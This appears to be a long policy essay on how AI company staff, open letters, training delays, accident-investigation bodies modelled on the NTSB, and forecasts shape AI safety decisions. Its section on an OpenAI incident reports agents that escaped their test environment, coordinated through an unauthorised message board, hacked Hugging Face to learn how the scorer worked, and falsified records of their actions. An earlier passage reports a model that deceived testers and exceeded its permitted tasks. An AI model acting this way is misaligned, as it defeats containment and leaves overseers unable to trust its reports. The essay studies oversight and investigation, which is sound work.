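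Staff can affect a release by testing the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model deceived people more than its predecessor had and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. An outsider without access to the model could not have produced this evidence. The researchers may not have had to overcome any resistance, since OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly defended the decision as a matter of company standards.

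Most employees cannot stop a launch themselves, but they can argue with the people who can, or refuse to work on a project. Refusal should hurt a company most when few others have the skills to replace the employees who refuse. Employees can also act together, as nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI did when they signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the signatories' companies were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

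Other insiders resign and explain why. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's products, quit in the autumn of 2026 and published the reasons in *The Atlantic*. Robinson thought that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without time to assess the risks, and that new rules would not help much unless the culture changed, the Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026). Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic the month before, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits Coxon's resignation with making worries about AI safety mainstream.

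Resigning can win a person a large audience, but it ends their access to unreleased models and internal meetings. The people who spoke to Mills stayed anonymous, so any employees among them could keep their jobs. But readers cannot tell how senior they were or whether their colleagues would agree with them.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 within a week. Senior executives also signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub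 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling how fast AI takes over AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped it attract signatures. People could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether the time to act had come.

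In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explain that the signatories implied that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should prepare a way to slow it down. Company staff have an unusual advantage in judging how close automation is, but not in judging what governments can do about it. Fist and Khan recommend preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

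The signatories turned to Washington because no company felt able to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but any company that does so alone falls behind the others. This limits what staff can achieve by persuading their own managers, because even a chief executive who agrees with them has to worry about what competitors will do.

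Many of the managers already agreed with the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, so it was only partly an example of employees putting pressure on their employers. The letter's demand was directed at the government, where the signatories, though insiders in the AI industry, held no posts. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, President Donald Trump refused, according to Alberto.

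There is better evidence that the letter influenced Anthropic. On September 2, Fortune (2026) quoted a company post which said that senior leaders and many employees had signed the letter, and promised to say more within weeks about how Anthropic would help to coordinate the pace of development. Amodei published an essay on the subject ten days later. The post comes close to naming the letter as a reason for the essay. It also shows that Anthropic was already planning to speak out by September 2, a week before *Time* published Coxon's account of leaving. However, Amodei had signed the letter too, so he may have been acting on views he already held.

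### A six-week delay and its effect

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

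Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep improving their methods, with help from existing models, so the training run should start late but with better techniques.

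The 14-day wait could matter more, because Anthropic would repeat it with each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept waiting while AI was speeding up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and that of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

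These estimates measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its next model, the delay will have done a lot of good even if it postpones dangerous AI by only three days.

No public evidence shows that pressure from staff caused the delay. Amodei did not give it as a reason, and Mills does not report that anyone she spoke to claimed credit. Her article about the internal debates appeared on November 24, six days before Amodei's announcement, but an Anthropic spokesperson already mentioned the delay in it. The company had disclosed the decision in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, as the sceptical blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anything employees said in November therefore came too late to cause the delay.

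Earlier pressure could have contributed to the delay. More than a thousand people in the industry had signed the July letter, and Coxon had resigned in September. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have had their own reasons to want its models protected from theft. So far, the delay shows that a chief executive can postpone a training run, but it provides little evidence of how much influence an engineer has.

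Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify even the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will know when pretraining begins. The blogger still believes something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The announcement did Anthropic no obvious commercial harm. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although index funds had to buy them at the close.

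### Whether to stay

Amodei argues that a responsible company at the front of the industry can improve its competitors through what he calls a "race to the top". The company adopts a safer practice, shows that it is workable, and attracts people who care about it. Other companies then copy the practice to avoid losing staff and customers. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's example from recruitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

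As an example of what the company has given up, Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of its Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. If he is right, safety-minded researchers have influence both by rejecting one company and by making another more successful. He has an interest in saying this, since he needs to recruit such researchers.

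Mowshowitz likes the recruitment effect but doubts the strategy of staying in the lead to set an example. He argues that this pushes rivals to develop superintelligence faster, and that a company could set much the same example from second place. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He worries that job candidates may tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

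Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, wrote an open letter to AI researchers titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks that companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes gives way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also distrusts the reasons people give themselves, because he played down the dangers of his own research for years while he loved doing it.

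He quotes Coxon, who found that many colleagues at Anthropic had resigned themselves to the race. They kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought the effort might spiral out of control. This seriously weakens the case for staying, because employees who have stopped trying to change the company's decisions are not using their access. However, Coxon's account is one person's impression, and more than a thousand people in the industry had signed a public letter only weeks earlier.

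Bengio is also looking for recruits. He asks researchers to consider groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has more than $200 million in commitments from the Canadian and German governments. That November, he was still urging AI researchers to reconsider their work, as CBS News reported in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

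Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this put his shares at risk. A year later, he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, which OpenAI would have been unlikely to let an employee write. Leaving gave him far more public influence. Most people who resign will not reach millions of readers, so it is harder to judge whether they would have more influence by leaving or by staying.

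The effect of a safety researcher's resignation depends largely on who would replace her. If the company can hire someone equally careful, her departure does little harm and frees her to speak. But leaving could do real damage if she is one of the few people whose objections can stop a launch. A mass resignation might slow a company down, but the colleagues who remained would probably be those least worried about the risks.

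Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI and later co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the whole industry needs a predictable pace that others can verify. Employees cannot secure such a pace either by staying at a company or by leaving it.

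## The case for legal powers, and how accident investigators work

An AI company holds most of the evidence about what its systems have done. Employees can argue for disclosure and outside groups can ask for records, but managers can refuse both. Some people who work on AI policy therefore think that neither insiders nor outsiders can do enough until a public body has legal powers over the companies. They often point to air crash investigators, who do not need an airline's permission to collect the wreckage.

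The best known of these is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It can make a company hand over evidence but cannot make the company fix anything, so it has to persuade people, much as a forecasting organisation does. Its advantage over a forecasting organisation is that it can support its arguments with evidence the company had to provide.

### Compelling evidence and ordering a remedy

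The power to compel evidence, such as by demanding documents, questioning witnesses or inspecting premises, is separate from the power to order a remedy, such as grounding an aircraft, withdrawing a product or imposing a fine. The NTSB has no authority to regulate transport or begin enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). If its investigators find a cracked engine part, they can test it in their laboratory and demand the maker's records, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, can order airlines to replace the part.

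The European Commission has both powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

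There are reasons not to give an investigator both powers. Engineers may speak less freely to someone who can fine their employer. The regulator may also have helped to cause the accident, by approving a bad design or ignoring complaints. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1974. The Board can therefore criticise the FAA without the department's permission. An AI regulator might likewise have accepted a safety plan that later failed, and would then be a poor judge of what went wrong.

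### How an NTSB investigation works

Congress requires the Board to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so it doesn't need an invitation. It takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year across all forms of transport. A single regional investigator often handles the crash of a private plane. After an airliner crash, an investigator-in-charge leads a team divided into groups that cover subjects such as engines, air traffic control and crew performance.

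Federal rules require the aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant records until the NTSB takes charge of them. Nobody may move the wreckage before then except for a few purposes, such as rescuing people or protecting the public. Engineers at the NTSB's laboratory then extract data from the recorders. They did this for 529 recorders and other devices in 2025, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

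Much of the evidence is usually away from the accident site, in a factory or an airline's offices. The Board's governing statute, chapter 11 of title 49 of the US Code, lets it subpoena witnesses and documents and take testimony under oath. If someone refuses, the Board can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Its staff may also inspect any record, process or facility related to the accident. An airline cannot keep its maintenance history out of the inquiry by agreeing a narrow list of questions in advance.

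The Board still needs help from the companies it investigates, because few people understand an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. It appoints companies, unions and agencies with relevant expertise as "parties" to the investigation. Their specialists join the investigation's groups and work under the Board's staff, but the Board excludes lawyers, insurers and people with claims for damages. Each party agrees in writing that only the Board may release information about the investigation.

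The party system lets companies with a lot to lose take part in establishing the facts, and the Board's subpoena power helps to make them follow its rules. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists details of the investigation into an Alaska Airlines jet that had lost a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) in flight. The Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any records it needed. A year later, the Board concluded that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

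Each group writes a factual report, which the Board places in a public file called the docket. For a major accident, the Board may also hold a public hearing. Its staff then draft an analysis, and the Board's members vote on the probable cause, which is the official explanation of why the accident happened. The president nominates these members and the Senate confirms them. The parties can submit their own conclusions but cannot vote.

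The Board then issues recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. By September 2025 it had issued 15,682, to more than 2,500 recipients. The secretary of transportation must answer each one in writing within 90 days. According to PolicyRisk's *§1135 Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the answer must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) sets a 30-day limit for urgent recommendations. Recipients do not have to carry out the recommendations, as the FAA notes in its database of the correspondence. Section 1135 does not bind private companies, and the Board's staff spend some of their time chasing replies.

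The statute also bars the use of any part of a Board accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Families who sue an airline can still use much of the factual material, such as flight data, but they have to prove fault themselves. The rule gives companies less reason to treat the investigation as preparation for the trial.

### How often people follow the Board's advice

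In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations because the recipient had done what it asked, or something close enough. It closed another 12 as "unacceptable", usually after the recipient had made clear that it would do no more. The latest acceptance rate for closed recommendations is therefore

113 / (113 + 12) = 90%.

The Board's long-run figure is a little lower. In 2019 the NTSB said recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* shows that the rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008.

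However, the 90% leaves out the recommendations that are still open, which numbered 1,143 in September 2025. Some of these are recent, but others have met years of resistance. The FAA's record is much worse than average. In 2025 the Board closed nine recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and six as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 60%. Another 60 remained open although the Board had judged the FAA's response unacceptable. If those also counted as refusals, the rate would fall to 9/75, or 12%. That figure is too low, because it compares one year's successes with refusals that built up over many years, but it shows how much the acceptance rate depends on when the Board closes the recommendations that an agency has resisted.

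The rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. In 2025 the Board counted a bulletin from the federal pipeline regulator as a success because the Board had asked only for a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. A requirement to install new equipment in thousands of aircraft would also count as one success. The Board itself decides what is acceptable, according to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

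Acceptance of a recommendation also does not prove that the Board changed anything. An airline that has just lost an aircraft has its own reasons to improve, and might have made the same repair without advice. The Board could raise its acceptance rate by recommending only what people already intend to do. Estimating its counterfactual effect would require comparing the accidents it investigated with similar ones that nobody investigated, and measuring the benefit of the changes. The Board did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, according to the NTSB's *status definitions*, a page archived in 2008.

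When the FAA refuses a recommendation, the public can at least read why. In 2019 the Board recommended a single set of safety standards for all commercial air tours in powered aircraft. The FAA replied that its interpretation of the existing rules, together with a new rule on safety management, dealt with the problem. The Board disagreed, and in 2025 it closed the recommendation and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable. Journalists and members of Congress can compare the two arguments, which they could not do if an official had ignored a confidential memo.

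Some of the Board's influence isn't counted in the acceptance rate, because companies change their practices before the investigation ends. The Board recorded 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025. For example, after a light-rail vehicle hit the bumper at the end of a line near Philadelphia, the transit agency worked with investigators and cut the approach speed at its terminals from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The agency might have done this anyway, but investigators who have just examined the vehicle are well placed to suggest quick changes.

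### The Washington midair collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The Board held a three-day hearing that summer and finished its investigation a year after the crash, with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It blamed failings by the FAA and the Army, including a route that brought helicopters too close to airliners.

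The secretary of transportation acted immediately on one set of the Board's recommendations, the urgent ones it issued about the airspace in March 2025. The secretary could restrict helicopter flights without a new law or new equipment, and few people would have defended the old route so soon after the crash.

It had much more trouble with its recommendation, repeated since 2008, to require a receiver called ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around them and can warn of a collision. Most aircraft near busy airports already broadcast their position through equipment called ADS-B Out. The FAA had not made the receiver compulsory, as CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) reports, and the airliner did not have one. The Board's modelling suggests that a warning system using ADS-B would have alerted the crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at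 35 seconds, according to UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026). The pilots' union says the crew actually had 19 seconds.

A Senate bill, the ROTOR Act, would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already had to carry ADS-B Out. A House bill, the ALERT Act, covered more of the Board's other recommendations but originally left the equipment to a rule-making process in which industry would have a large role. An NTSB table comparing the bills across five types of airspace showed that ROTOR required ADS-B In in all five, as the Board had recommended, and ALERT in none.

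The Senate passed ROTOR unanimously in December 2025. The Pentagon endorsed the bill but withdrew its support days before the House voted in February, citing the cost and the risk to military security. The bill fell one vote short, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*.

Both sides wanted the Board's approval. When a newspaper reported that the NTSB supported ALERT, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy called the claim "flat-out wrong", according to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act*. House members then amended the bill to require collision-warning technology by the end of 2031. AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reports that the Board thought the bill now properly addressed its recommendations, although the pilots' union still wanted equipment built into the cockpit. The House passed the amended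 bill 396 to 10.

That left each chamber with its own bill. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported in July that the Board had pressed Congress to reconcile them. In October the Army released its own investigation, which found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management" and added urgency to the talks, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

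On November 17, 2026, the leaders of the two transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out, according to Walsh (2026) in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. By early December they still had not agreed on rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Congress had therefore not yet passed the law, almost two years after the crash and 18 years after the Board first recommended the equipment.

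The changes to ALERT are good evidence of the Board's influence. The Board published a specific objection, House members rewrote that part of the bill, and the Board then approved the result. This comes close to a textual trace, though the pilots' union, the victims' families and leading senators had made similar objections. It is harder to say whether the Board's investigation caused Congress to act. The recommendation had been available for 17 years before 67 people died, and the families campaigned hard afterwards. The Board had a remedy ready when the policy window opened, and *AI 2040* is meant to provide one for AI. Unlike *AI 2040*, the Board could also show, second by second, how its remedy might have changed a particular accident.

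The Pentagon's part in the dispute shows the limit of this kind of persuasion. The Board didn't need the Army's permission to publish its evidence about the helicopter. But the Pentagon, which oversees the Army, could still object to the remedy, and the Board had no vote on it.

### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing AI has had to an NTSB investigation took place in the summer of 2026. During testing that July, OpenAI agents left their environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

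| | NTSB inquiry into the Washington collision | METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The Board needed none | OpenAI agreed on July 29, 2026 |
| Time | About a year | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Dates in scope | The Board decided, and also studied close calls from earlier years | OpenAI set them as June 26 to July 13 |
| Questions | The Board decided | Seven, under an agreement with OpenAI |
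| Evidence | Subpoena and inspection | Requests to OpenAI |
| Redactions | The Board controls its report, but the law protects some material, such as trade secrets | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Payment | Congress funds the Board | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | Public hearing, docket and final report | Report on August 26, 2026 |

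Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In at least 7% of the transcripts, the researchers also found that agents had deliberately falsified the record of their actions, though only in small and obvious trials.

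OpenAI could have kept most of these substantial findings secret. It also gave the researchers more access than the original terms required. It had planned a two-day visit, during which they worked with about 285 transcripts. When they pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The visitors also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The public could read a detailed account six weeks after the attack, whereas the NTSB's final report on the Washington collision took a year.

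But the agreement left out the questions that matter most for preventing another incident. The researchers were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The period covered excluded earlier incidents in training and the days after July 13 when agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Air crash investigators working on similar terms could describe the last flight in detail but could not examine how the aircraft had been maintained.

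Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was reasonable to ask, and the impossible tasks did contribute, but it was also the question most likely to direct attention away from OpenAI's models and towards another party's test.

The researchers believed that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the report. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish at most 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Readers have to trust the researchers' judgment about what is missing.

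Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB also has to work with manufacturers, but Boeing cannot respond to a critical report by declining to take part in the next investigation.

The three researchers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes accepted the attackers' point of view too readily. The researchers did not catch the agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. An investigator with its own computers could at least have compared the results with those of another company's model.

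OpenAI also had no legal duty to respond to its investigators' criticisms. By contrast, when the Department of Transportation refuses an NTSB recommendation, the secretary must publicly explain why.

### What a full AI investigation would need

METR had asked for much more access in general proposals it published the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to:

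- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing part of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would provide the best evidence of a cause, and would probably be the most expensive method.

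At OpenAI, the researchers got the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts. They could not search the training data, which was outside the scope of the inquiry. They also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Deactivating and encrypting the model may have been a sensible precaution, but a model that nobody can run is of little use to an investigator. A legal duty to preserve evidence would therefore have to cover the model's weights and a safe way to run them.

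US Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has introduced a bill to create a permanent investigator, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would have five members, the power to subpoena evidence and a duty to publish its findings and recommendations. It would have no regulatory powers, so its design is close to the NTSB's. It would also study near misses and run a voluntary system for reporting them anonymously.

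Markey's board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, especially those that affect critical infrastructure. That would clearly include an AI agent hacking a power company, but it might not include an agent misleading its developers about a safety test without breaking into a computer system, even though the consequences could be just as serious. A broader law would have to define an AI incident, which would be difficult because AI incidents have no clear marker comparable to a wrecked aircraft.

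The United States has already tried something similar with weaker powers. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board to examine major hacks. The board could not subpoena evidence, and it was based on an executive order rather than a statute. In 2024 it published a scathing report on Microsoft's security, with Microsoft's cooperation. The following January, a new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another hack. An AI investigator would need its own statute to outlast a change of government.

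Companies can object that an investigator would put their secrets at risk. Anyone who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, whereas nobody could build an airliner from a stolen piece of wreckage. A detailed public account of an attack could also teach others to repeat it. The NTSB handles trade secrets by letting its staff see more than they may publish, and an AI investigator could do the same. It could also examine models on the company's premises, as METR did, so that the weights never left the building. Its staff would still become a target for foreign spies.

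Cost is a weaker objection. The NTSB runs on about $145 million a year and has around 445 positions. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI, and METR had documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions at four companies. If each of those needed as much computing as the Hugging Face inquiry, the total would be

44 × $400,000 = $17.6 million,

or about an eighth of the NTSB's budget. Most incidents would need far less, though retraining a model to test a cause could cost far more. Hiring would probably be harder than paying for computers, because the people able to do this work can earn much higher salaries at the companies they would investigate.

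An AI investigator could also get in the way of other agencies. After a serious hack, the police may want to question the same engineers, and a regulator may want the same records to support a fine. The NTSB's statute generally gives its investigation priority, but if the attorney general decides that someone may have caused the accident deliberately, the FBI takes over. This rule would be hard to apply to AI agents. Hacking is a crime, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, but perhaps no human intended the attack.

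Speed is a more serious problem. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a recommendation that arrives after a year can still protect millions of passengers. An AI company may have replaced the model involved several times by then. An investigator could publish early findings and urgent recommendations, as the NTSB did six weeks after the Washington collision. It should also focus on practices that outlast any single model, such as how a company isolates its test systems and who is alerted when an agent escapes.

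Even a fast investigator normally starts work only after an incident, and people who fear that the first major AI accident could be irreversible will not want to wait for it. Investigating near misses would partly solve this problem. After the Washington collision, the Board's staff searched flight and safety records from previous years for close encounters between helicopters and airliners. Those records contained warnings, but nobody with the power to close the route had acted on them before the collision.

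## Which decisions can be traced to AI forecasts

Some sceptics think most AI forecasts have been wasted because nobody acted on them. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026), he estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He thinks nobody can point to a decision that was clearly better as a result.

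### The dispute over funding

Abramovitch compares forecasting with other causes that effective altruists support. Campaigners against battery cages can count the hens that no longer live in them, and a charity that hands out malaria nets can estimate how many lives it has saved. AI advocacy groups can name bills that have passed or nearly passed. He says forecasters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it might solve, and that they can spend years on forecasting and feel productive because they enjoy being right when others are wrong. If forecasting were so useful, he would expect most of the money to go to teams answering important questions, but it has gone to platforms and software.

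The $100 million is a poor guide to how much donors have spent on influencing AI policy. Abramovitch added up grants from a funder's spreadsheets, and many of those grants paid for general forecasting platforms and tools. He listed the Swift Centre among the groups that had received millions, but it replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients. Another commenter guessed that about $10 million a year goes to forecasting about AI and the long-term future, including *AI 2027* and METR. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025 and has since closed, though Coefficient Giving can still pay for forecasts from its other budgets.

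Some forecasters agree with part of the criticism. Abramovitch mainly criticised judgmental forecasting, and Eli Lifland, who still runs an annual survey of AI forecasts, conceded that the method's track record so far "isn't great". Lifland moved to scenarios because he thinks they can give people new ways to think about a problem, which matters more to him than the numbers. Abramovitch doubts the scenarios too, and expects the predictions in *AI 2027* to be so far off that people who worry about AI safety will lose credibility for raising a false alarm.

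Josh Rosenberg, FRI's co-founder and chief executive, wrote the longest reply and began by declaring his interest. He said that FRI had informed AI companies' decisions about their safety frameworks, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at British and American agencies. He could not publish most of the details. FRI shows its confidential case studies to its funders, who judge how much the work achieved.

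Abramovitch answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. This incentive is a reason to discount Rosenberg's judgment, but his examples may still be true. The funders are better placed to check them, although they may also prefer to believe that they spent their money well.

Rosenberg also said his own field's impact had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. Experts and superforecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve, and FRI has not yet worked out which of them officials should trust. Forecasts are most useful alongside detailed research that explains the reasoning, but for many subjects that research doesn't exist. FRI has also found surprisingly few experts who expect AI to transform the world soon, which makes it harder to test that view against more gradual ones.

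Another commenter pointed out that Rosenberg's reply would have contained very little without its AI examples. Rosenberg agreed that donors should compare most of FRI's work with other AI projects. This sets a higher standard, because the same money could pay for a campaign for an AI law or for more tests of dangerous models.

Abramovitch's comparison favours causes whose results are easy to count, such as the number of hens kept in cages. The effect of a forecast is harder to isolate, because a minister who has read one may make a slightly different decision for several reasons at once. Campaigns can be hard to assess too, since a bill that passes after a campaign might have passed without it. Few think tanks could meet the standard he sets for forecasters. A researcher who works on the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results, said in the same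 discussion that she knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions, though she was working on one. Until such trials have results, the available evidence consists of statements, citations and meetings.

### Who read *AI 2027*

JD Vance is the most powerful known reader of the AI Futures Project's work. In May 2025 he gave an interview to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (Catholic News Agency, 2025), who had already interviewed the project's Daniel Kokotajlo on his podcast. Vance said he was worried about AI and told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on".

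He did not name the paper. Axios' *First look* (2026) and others say he read *AI 2027*. They are almost certainly right, but their accounts probably all go back to this one remark.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." One critic concluded that the scenario had failed, because its most important reader had come away thinking about the race with China. A defender replied that Washington had viewed new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause was an impressive result for a single piece of writing.

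Choosing between these interpretations would require knowing what Vance thought before he read the scenario. He might have given Douthat the same answer without it. He also did not say that it had affected any decision, so his remark shows only that he had read it.

The scenario's large audience is even weaker evidence of its effect on policy. The AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and according to the introduction to the podcast episode *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, over a million people read the scenario in the same period. The visitor count includes people who stopped reading after the first paragraph. Members of the team also spoke at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. Those audiences were much smaller but probably included more people who work on AI or advise governments.

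Some legislators have talked about rogue AI in similar terms, but they did not need a forecast to do so. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, played a clip from the 1999 film *The Matrix* and told his colleagues that its AI army was a form of AGI. He called the nightmare scenario "a wake-up call for Congress" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A speech would be better evidence of *AI 2027*'s influence if the speaker named that scenario or repeated something distinctive from it.

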